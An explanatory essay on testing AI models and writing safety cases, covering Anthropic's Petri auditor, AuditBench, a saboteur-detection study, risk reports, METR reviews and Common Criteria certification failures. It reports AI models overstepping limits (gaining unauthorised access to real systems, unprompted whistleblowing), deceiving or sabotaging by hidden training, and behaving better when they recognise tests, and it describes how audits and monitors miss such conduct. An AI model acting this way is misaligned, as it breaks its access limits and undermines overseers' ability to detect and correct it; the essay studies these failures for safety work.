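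Human red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and smaller organisations may be unable to afford it on this scale. Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material they see. As models become more expert, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT to automate some of its red teaming, though people still decide what to look for. PyRIT generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies. This lets the team cover more possibilities and repeat the same test many times, which matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

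Anthropic released a more independent tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation or behaviour to investigate. For example, the researcher might want to know whether a model that oversees a company's email would use blackmail to preserve its goals. An AI model called the auditor then plans the test, plays the part of the user, and invents the documents and software the scene requires. It adapts to what the tested model does and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. Another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other faults, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

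Anthropic says its Petri tool lets a researcher test an idea with only minutes of hands-on work. The first published trial ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 and put each model through 362 conversations, which three judges scored separately. The company has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

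Such audits are now part of the evidence for a release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on its automated audit.

The low cost also makes it easier to find out why a strange behaviour occurs. Anthropic had noticed that some models, given enough freedom and access to information, tried to tell outsiders about apparent wrongdoing by a simulated employer. It used Petri to change one part of the scene at a time. Models reported more often when their instructions gave them more independence and when the company's leaders were involved. Some tried to report even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

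AI tools can search old records as well. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts, far more than its staff could have read in a reasonable time. But the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

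### What an AI auditor may miss

People still supply the seed instructions that Petri starts from. When writing them, Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time brainstorming possible behaviours and situations, including some that seem implausible. Petri's current version comes with more than 170 built-in seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The auditor improvises within each one, but a developer that runs only the built-in set comes close to using a fixed list.

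For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator had only an ordinary chat interface, and in 30.9% when it also had Petri's transcripts.

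Petri's effect varied widely between hidden behaviours. The investigator recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 without it. For a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37 when it used Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited help to its default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The best result, 58%, came from a tool in which a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts, though this tool helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. Even with the right evidence, the investigator sometimes failed to reach the right conclusion. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do better.

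An AI auditor may also have the same faults as the model it tests. Both may come from one developer, and even competitors train their models on much of the same public text. If the auditor and target both treat mild flattery as politeness, the auditor is unlikely to test for it, and a similar judge may not penalize it. For its Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic used auditors from two developers and judges from three. This should help with faults specific to one developer's models, but not with those they all share.

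Some judgements need people. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI graders can recognise hate speech but are less reliable on specialised questions about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. They also want people from different cultures to help decide what counts as harm, and human testers to judge how a distressed user might take a reply.

Models may also recognise a scene as a test and behave better than usual. After Anthropic made Petri's scenes more realistic, the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test fell by a median of 47%. The changes also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, so some models never noticed those opportunities. In later work, Anthropic compared scenes built by an AI auditor with real use. The auditor's scenes were judged more realistic in only 4.6% of comparisons when it invented everything itself, and in 32.8% when it had real instructions,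 tools and code.

Anthropic also uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and in the worst case such a model could deliberately undermine the assessment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's audit would catch a saboteur. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seeds. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. A human researcher who did not know which models were which then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

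The automated system had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found many of the telling examples in transcripts with high scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", a category broad enough to include problems that nobody had defined. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an auditor, so this was a relatively easy test.

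## The case for joining both in a written risk argument

When Anthropic tested whether its audit would catch a saboteur, the automated system found most of the evidence but then lost it among thousands of other results. Developers face a larger version of this problem before a release, when they have to interpret scores from fixed tests, reports from red teamers and perhaps the results of an uplift trial together. Some researchers and companies think developers should do this in a written argument that uses both fixed tests and adversarial analysis, and that outsiders can challenge.

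The best-known form of written risk argument is the safety case, which engineers used long before AI companies did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Each one concerns a particular use in a particular setting, so a system that is safe enough for one customer may need a new argument for another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

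### A small safety case

Suppose a company has built an AI chemistry tutor for schools. It decides beforehand that no more than one dangerous request in 5,000 may produce usable instructions for an explosive. The main claim of its safety case is that the tutor meets this standard. Three sub-claims support it, each with some evidence and an acknowledged doubt.

- The tutor refuses dangerous requests. On a standard test it refused 990 out of 1,000, though all the requests were in English.
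- A separate filter blocks dangerous answers that the tutor gives anyway. It blocked 495 out of 500 sample answers, though real answers may be longer than the samples.
- Staff suspend pupils who keep trying. In a drill they used the filter's alerts to catch 19 out of 20 pretend offenders within a day, though they might be slower in a busy week.

The tutor therefore answers about one dangerous request in 100, and the filter misses about one dangerous answer in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, about one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through, which is well within the standard.

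The company then gives a chemistry teacher an afternoon to try whatever she likes. She asks for a printable worksheet and notices that the tutor sends it as a file. She wonders whether the filter checks files, so she asks for some dangerous material as worksheets. The tutor refuses most of these requests. When the tutor does answer, the filter doesn't react, because the filter reads only the text in the chat window.

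The test results were all correct, but they supported the sub-claim about the filter only if the filter screens everything the tutor writes, and nobody had checked that it did. For worksheets, about one dangerous request in 100 gets through, which is 50 times the limit, even if the tutor refuses as reliably as it did in the test. The sub-claim about suspensions also fails, because staff rely on the filter's alerts and would never hear about a pupil who asked only for worksheets.

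The teacher's discovery removes the support for two of the three sub-claims in the written argument, although in a table of test results it would be only a few bad entries beside about 1,500 good ones. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater. The company can make the filter read files, or release the tutor without worksheets, and then argue its case again.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in the protection from its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic then raised its assessment of that risk.

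### Arguing for a standard or reporting a level

A safety case argues that a system meets some standard. If the tutor's company can't repair the filter or remove the worksheets, it has no safety case, and a rule that requires one would stop the release. A risk report states how large the developer thinks the risk is, even if that estimate is unwelcome. The same company could report that pupils will sometimes get instructions for explosives, explain why it thinks better chemistry lessons are worth that risk, and release the tutor.

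The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains both ideas. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends something close to safety cases. For example, it thinks a developer whose models have extensive access to sensitive systems should make a strong argument that those models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments partly because of competition, and it does not promise to meet these standards if its rivals don't. It unconditionally promises only to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also makes a stricter promise that applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that case, it will delay development and release until it has the strong argument.

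Each risk report must explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assessed, present the evidence about its models and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in the company's governance, must also approve the report.

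These rules require Anthropic to explain its decisions, but they set no level of risk at which it must withhold a model. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it can release a model with smaller improvements between reports without one.

In practice a risk report can look much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, devotes a long section to misalignment, in which a model acts on goals that its developers did not intend. The section makes eight main claims, several with sub-claims of their own, and then lists ways in which they could be wrong. One claim is that the models very probably do not have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons:

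- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that it designed adversarially
- the particular way it trained these models
- the results of its alignment assessment, the company's tests for misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic thinks that two of these reasons each make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they do not share a weakness, as the tutor's filter and suspensions did. For example, a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could mislead both the alignment assessment and the people who judged its predecessors. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the ways it could be wrong.

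Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Making this claim in writing can help with risks that nobody has listed. Anthropic has to defend its list of threats as complete, which a developer working through a checklist never has to do, so a critic who thinks of a missing threat knows which claim to challenge. But writing the argument does not guarantee that anyone will think of the missing threat. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, though this hardly counts as an outside check.

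### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

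*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe training. The training team must cover how it keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, how it confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The guidelines combine open-ended and fixed work. Red teamers must keep attacking the confinement to find new weaknesses, while a monitoring system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

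Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

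This comes close to combining open-ended search with a fixed rule. Nobody has to predict the problem, but OpenAI has decided beforehand how to respond. People still have to judge whether a discovery is serious enough to threaten the argument. OpenAI was still introducing the procedure when it published the guidelines, which govern training rather than release. Its Safety Advisory Group has no veto over releases.

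### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic began with a pilot report on misalignment risk from the models it had deployed by summer 2025. It rated the risk very low and published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR has since examined several of the company's arguments.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly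 speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

The August report made the harder claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards or its success in training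 the models to behave well.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low because the model was not yet capable enough to be dangerous, and that reason will not last. A more capable model would need a different argument, and the reviewers found the possible replacements weak. A release committee would want to know this before considering the next model, but could not learn it from a rating of "low".

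The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, after getting extensive access to other data that Anthropic had not made public, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

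In each of these reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but found fault with part of the case for it. The criticism was useful but late. The May review appeared after Opus 4.6 was already in use, and the two autumn reviews covered models that Anthropic had been running since at least July. Reviews this late can influence the next release, but not the decision to release the model under review.

Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. In a full external review, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But the policy requires a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has also removed so much from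 the public version that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews and regards the practice as an experiment.

### Authors who look for support

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them know which conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they may collect evidence for it and stop looking for flaws. The classic example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

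The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that leaking fuel had most probably met a very hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger in time. The people who worked on the actual safety case generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the job as documenting that safety, and left many hazards unresolved.

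AI developers may reason in the same way. Anthropic gives four reasons for doubting that its models have hidden misalignment, and the first is its experience with earlier models. That experience is real evidence, but so was the Nimrod's record, which provided little information about a fault that had not yet caused a fire. An AI developer's record is also much shorter, and each new model differs from the last far more than an ageing aircraft changes from one year to the next.

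Haddon-Cave wanted authors to write "risk cases" instead of safety cases, so that they would concentrate on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers have since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar aim, since a report can be complete without reaching a favourable conclusion, but the company writes them about its own products.

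A better reply may be to have somebody else look for flaws. OpenAI's dissenting report does this inside the company, and open-ended testers can supply the dissenter with evidence that the argument's writers did not look for. This works only if employees can disagree without fearing for their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protest against their dismissal from its safety staff. Wang had helped lead the safety case programme. They write that OpenAI's handling of the matter has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, though the letter gives only one side of the dispute.

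Outsiders can also write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside assessor isn't tempted to defend its own product, though METR still needed the companies' cooperation.

### Paper safety

A safety case can also become paperwork that people complete because a rule requires it, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, fear that this could happen to AI safety cases. They support safety cases for frontier AI, but think that AI researchers have borrowed the name from engineering without enough of the method.

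Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the aircraft leaves service. Makers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of careful decisions at every earlier stage. In much of the AI literature, the safety case starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to deploy because testers could not find anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would accept this argument on its own. They want AI developers' safety cases to cover earlier decisions, such as whether to change a model's training to limit what it can do with dangerous materials.

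They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published example puts test evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The tutor's company made the same mistake when it used the filter's test score to support a claim about everything the tutor writes. If the company had had to write out why the score supported that claim, it might have noticed the files before the teacher did.

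Other critics would give up on safety cases. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to poorly done safety cases. They give a similar answer to Bowen and colleagues, who worry that testing can stop as soon as the developer has one convincing argument. The British military, for example, keeps reassessing its equipment for as long as the equipment is in service.

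The comparison with engineering is only partly convincing. An engine's designers know why each part is there, whereas AI developers have to find out what a model can do after training it. The risk argument will therefore depend more on tests of the finished product than it does in aviation, so testing for the wrong things is a greater danger. Developers can still explain their choices of training data, rewards and limits on the model's access. OpenAI's guidelines are a step towards this because they ask for an argument before training continues.

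These documents are also so long that few outsiders have time to examine them properly. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. The company also withheld some of the material that mattered to its reviewers. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can tell the company if they think the public version leaves out too much.

### What companies have promised

A written argument can combine fixed tests and open search only if the developer does both. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies scored much better for describing thresholds than for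 promising to look for unknown risks.

| What the framework should contain | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming to find new kinds of risk | All between 0% and 10% |
| Use of red-team findings to revise the company's account of how harm could occur | All 10% or below |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | Nine at 10% or below |
| Capability thresholds in words | Up to 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) |
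| Capability thresholds in numbers | Eight at 10% or below |

On this scale, 50% means a moderately good treatment with important gaps, and 10% means a bare mention. Amazon and G42 note that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already identified. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 54% overall by copying its competitors' best practice on every point, but there is almost no practice to copy on the search for unknown risks.

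The scores measure what companies promise, which may be less than they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish findings from open-ended testing, and they may do more of it than their frameworks require. But work that a company has not promised is easy to cut when a launch is late. The researchers also had to make some subjective judgements, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They assessed Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026. The new version requires Anthropic to explain how it chooses which threats to assess, but does not require its risk reports to include a search for new ones.

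### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the companies' frameworks. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

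Signatories must also list other risks their model might pose to society and decide which are serious enough to assess. Their model evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities. The Code ties this testing to risks the developer has already identified, so the requirement falls somewhat short of a duty to explore freely. Even so, a company that ran only a fixed set of benchmarks would not meet it.

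The Code also requires something close to a safety case. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which amounts to naming possible defeaters in advance. The public may see only a summary, so the AI Office is often the only outsider able to attack the full argument.

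California's SB 53 relies more on a fixed list. Its definition of "catastrophic" risk covers foreseeable incidents of about the same scale as those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but only those in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks and use outside evaluators, but the law does not expressly require them to search for dangers outside the definition.

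A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the company to promise less. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents, so the state may still learn of an unlisted danger after it causes an incident.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, examines how to put SB 53 into effect. It describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check what they say. The researchers think California still needs more people and organisations who can do these checks,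 and must ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

California has not yet decided how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and Singer and colleagues expect such early choices to shape how the state manages these risks for years. If the state demands precise tests and pass marks, enforcement becomes easier, but companies may focus on those tests and do less open-ended work. California could partly avoid this by requiring companies to carry out an open-ended search, without specifying what to look for, and to report who did it, how long they had and what they found.

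## What security certification caught and what it missed

Governments long ago faced the same choice as California with computer security, and mostly chose written criteria. For about 40 years, companies have had to meet published standards to sell secure products to governments or banks. These standards have the longest record of any fixed criteria in computing, and that record includes many products that passed and later turned out to have serious flaws.

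### From the Ware Report to Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, American defence agencies were buying computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals. They needed to know whether such a machine could keep classified information from users who had no right to see it. A task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation studied the problem. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, set out its advice, and the document became known as the Ware Report. It recommended three kinds of certification:

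- Design certification, in which a team separate from the designers and users checks that the safeguards work.
- Installation certification, which checks that the safeguards are working in the machine as installed, and that the staff's procedures support them.
- Recertification at intervals, and after any malfunction or significant change.

The task force did not think a list of tests would be enough. It wanted outsiders to do some of the testing and unannounced attempts to break into the most sensitive systems. It warned that nobody had thoroughly understood or catalogued the ways these systems could fail. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) still called the available techniques for breaking in "quite primitive".

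*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces how the Ware Report influenced later security standards. The report's procedures became the basis for the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, usually called the Orange Book, which the National Security Agency (NSA) used to evaluate products. The Orange Book influenced two widely used standards, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that store secret keys and encrypt data. Common Criteria is an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and several European schemes around 2000. Companies have used it for smart cards, firewalls, and devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

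All three standards certify designs. They do not cover installation, so a certified product may still be insecure where a customer actually uses it.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of it, that a company wants to certify. The company describes it in a security target, a document that lists the threats, the security functions that should counter them, the evidence evaluators will need, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. The company can write this document from scratch or start from a protection profile, a template for a type of product such as an operating system.

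The company also chooses an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, evaluators check the company's claims more thoroughly, but the claims may still be modest. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a program that reliably paints the screen red. It could earn a good rating and still be useless to a customer who needs a black screen.

A commercial laboratory with a government licence then examines the product and its documents. The company selects and pays the laboratory. If the laboratory's report is favourable, a government body issues the certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The security target and a summary report are public, but the laboratory's detailed methods and results usually stay confidential.

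### Assumptions that leave out the attackers

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on the certification, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The certificate covered only particular versions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*.

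Microsoft had used a protection profile derived from one of the Orange Book's classes, and it used the same profile for later versions of Windows. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and required protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. It explicitly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* quotes further assumptions from the profile, including that competent people would manage the system and that every computer it communicated with would be under the same management.

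Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained that the certification meant ordinary customers should not connect Windows 2000 to the internet, use it for email, or install software unless they completely trusted the developer. Those are normal uses of an office computer, so most customers could learn very little about their own risk from the certificate.

Shapiro also wrongly claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. A blog reply, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), quotes the official method, which requires evaluators to study a sample of the code, and more if they find cause for concern. But his main objection stands, because even a perfect examination would only have confirmed that Windows 2000 met requirements that were too weak.

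The profile explicitly excluded hostile attackers, but a customer who read only "EAL4" would not have known. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation". He thought the people behind Common Criteria were so worried about making security look impossibly difficult that they modestly exaggerated what the levels meant.

Other companies have made similar assumptions. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluators accepted that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The camera's network connection, an obvious way to attack it, therefore probably went untested.

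### A boundary that leaves out the important part

Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module, to protect the keys behind cash machines and card payments. It had the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. Layers of protective mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors guarded against attempts to open it.

The evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that banks ran on the module to control how keys were used. That program was meant to prevent any one person from obtaining the most sensitive keys. In 2001 Bond showed that someone could bypass this safeguard by combining operations the program allowed, without touching the physical defences.

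The evaluators may have done everything that FIPS 140 required. As with the chemistry tutor whose filter didn't check the worksheets, the test result was correct but covered too little of the product. The Ware Report had warned about this in 1970, when its task force doubted that tests could show whether the boundary between certified and uncertified parts of a system would hold. Murdoch and colleagues add that because certification is expensive, companies tend to certify the most convenient part of a product, which may not be the most important.

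### A check that nobody completed

Shops use PIN entry devices to read customers' cards and PINs. The checklist for these devices, a Common Criteria protection profile, required them to detect or resist any attempt to add equipment that records PINs. But Murdoch, Anderson and a colleague showed that several devices on the market failed to prevent this. One of them, the Ingenico i3300, was easy to tamper with, and criminals were already attacking it in similar ways.

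The i3300's makers advertised that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the certification report and the name of the laboratory but could get neither. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the device, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association, APACS, ran its own scheme and called such products "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would have noticed.

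Even the complete process gives laboratories a reason to be lenient, because a company can choose a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster. Some of the stricter laboratories complained that they had lost business. The NSA's evaluators did not have to please customers in this way. Governments can withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened.

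Murdoch and colleagues are not neutral, since they helped find the flaws they describe. But the i3300 clearly did not meet the profile's requirements.

### Which failures come from having a list

Windows 2000 and the IBM module passed because the scope of each evaluation was fixed beforehand and left out something important. Open-ended testers might have done better if they had been free to question the scope. A red team hired to attack only the hardware will also miss flaws in the software.

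The PIN devices failed for a different reason. Their profile included the right requirement, but the people responsible for checking it had little reason to be strict, and nobody completed the final check. The same incentives would weaken open-ended testing, perhaps more, because a company could choose a friendly red team or give it too little time, and no document would list what the testers should have done. Having a written requirement helped Murdoch and colleagues prove that the i3300 fell short.

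These three cases provide little evidence about dangers that nobody foresaw. The missing questions about Windows and the IBM module were obvious, but the people who set the scope had decided not to ask them.

### What 5,356 certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic looked for patterns across the whole Common Criteria scheme. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and wrote software to extract information from more than 10,000 accompanying documents. They then searched for the certified products in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known security flaws.

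The certificates and the database often use different names for the same product, so the software accepted a match only if the manufacturer was identical, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct. Requiring closer matches would have excluded many correct ones.

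The software linked 362 certified products, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. The real share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. The researchers left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis, since that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, though the companies may have repaired some of them before the evaluation. But at least one product was certified with three publicly known flaws, which the company fixed in an update three years later.

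Most of the flaws were of familiar types. The most common were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, followed by failures to check input properly. Open-source software has much the same mix of flaws. Certification therefore did not reliably rule out even the kinds of mistake that evaluators know to look for.

The researchers also tested whether stricter requirements went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities while a certificate was valid. They tested nine kinds of requirement and the overall assurance level. In the table, −1 means that a stricter requirement always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relationship.

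| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Control of changes to the product (methods) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Control of changes to the product (items covered) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | No clear link | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of functions and interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
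| Statement of security objectives | −0.07 | No clear link |
| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | No clear link |
| Procedures for repairing flaws | No clear link | No clear link |
| Overall assurance level | No clear link | −0.28 |

Stricter requirements made almost no difference to the number of known vulnerabilities. The requirements were modestly correlated with lower severity (−0.24 to −0.35), though Janovsky and colleagues describe this relationship as strong.

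Even these figures are weak evidence that certification makes products safer. Companies choose their own assurance level, and a company willing to pay for a high one may already write better software. Each level also bundles requirements together, so they tend to rise together. Vulnerability assessment and careful record-keeping of changes have nearly identical correlations with severity, so the figures cannot show whether searching for flaws helped or whether well-run companies simply do both.

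The database is also an imperfect measure of security. It contains only reported flaws, and researchers pay more attention to some products than to others. The software counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the evaluators had never examined. The study had no comparison group of similar uncertified products. The database may also omit flaws that a laboratory found and the company repaired before certification, so outsiders can't count what certification caught, although they can count many of the flaws it missed.

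### An audit of the standard itself

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, looked for faults in Common Criteria without testing any products. They treated the standard as an argument that a certified product has adequate protection. Graydon set out the evidence the standard requires, connected each piece to the claim it should support, and looked for gaps, much as a reviewer would with a safety case.

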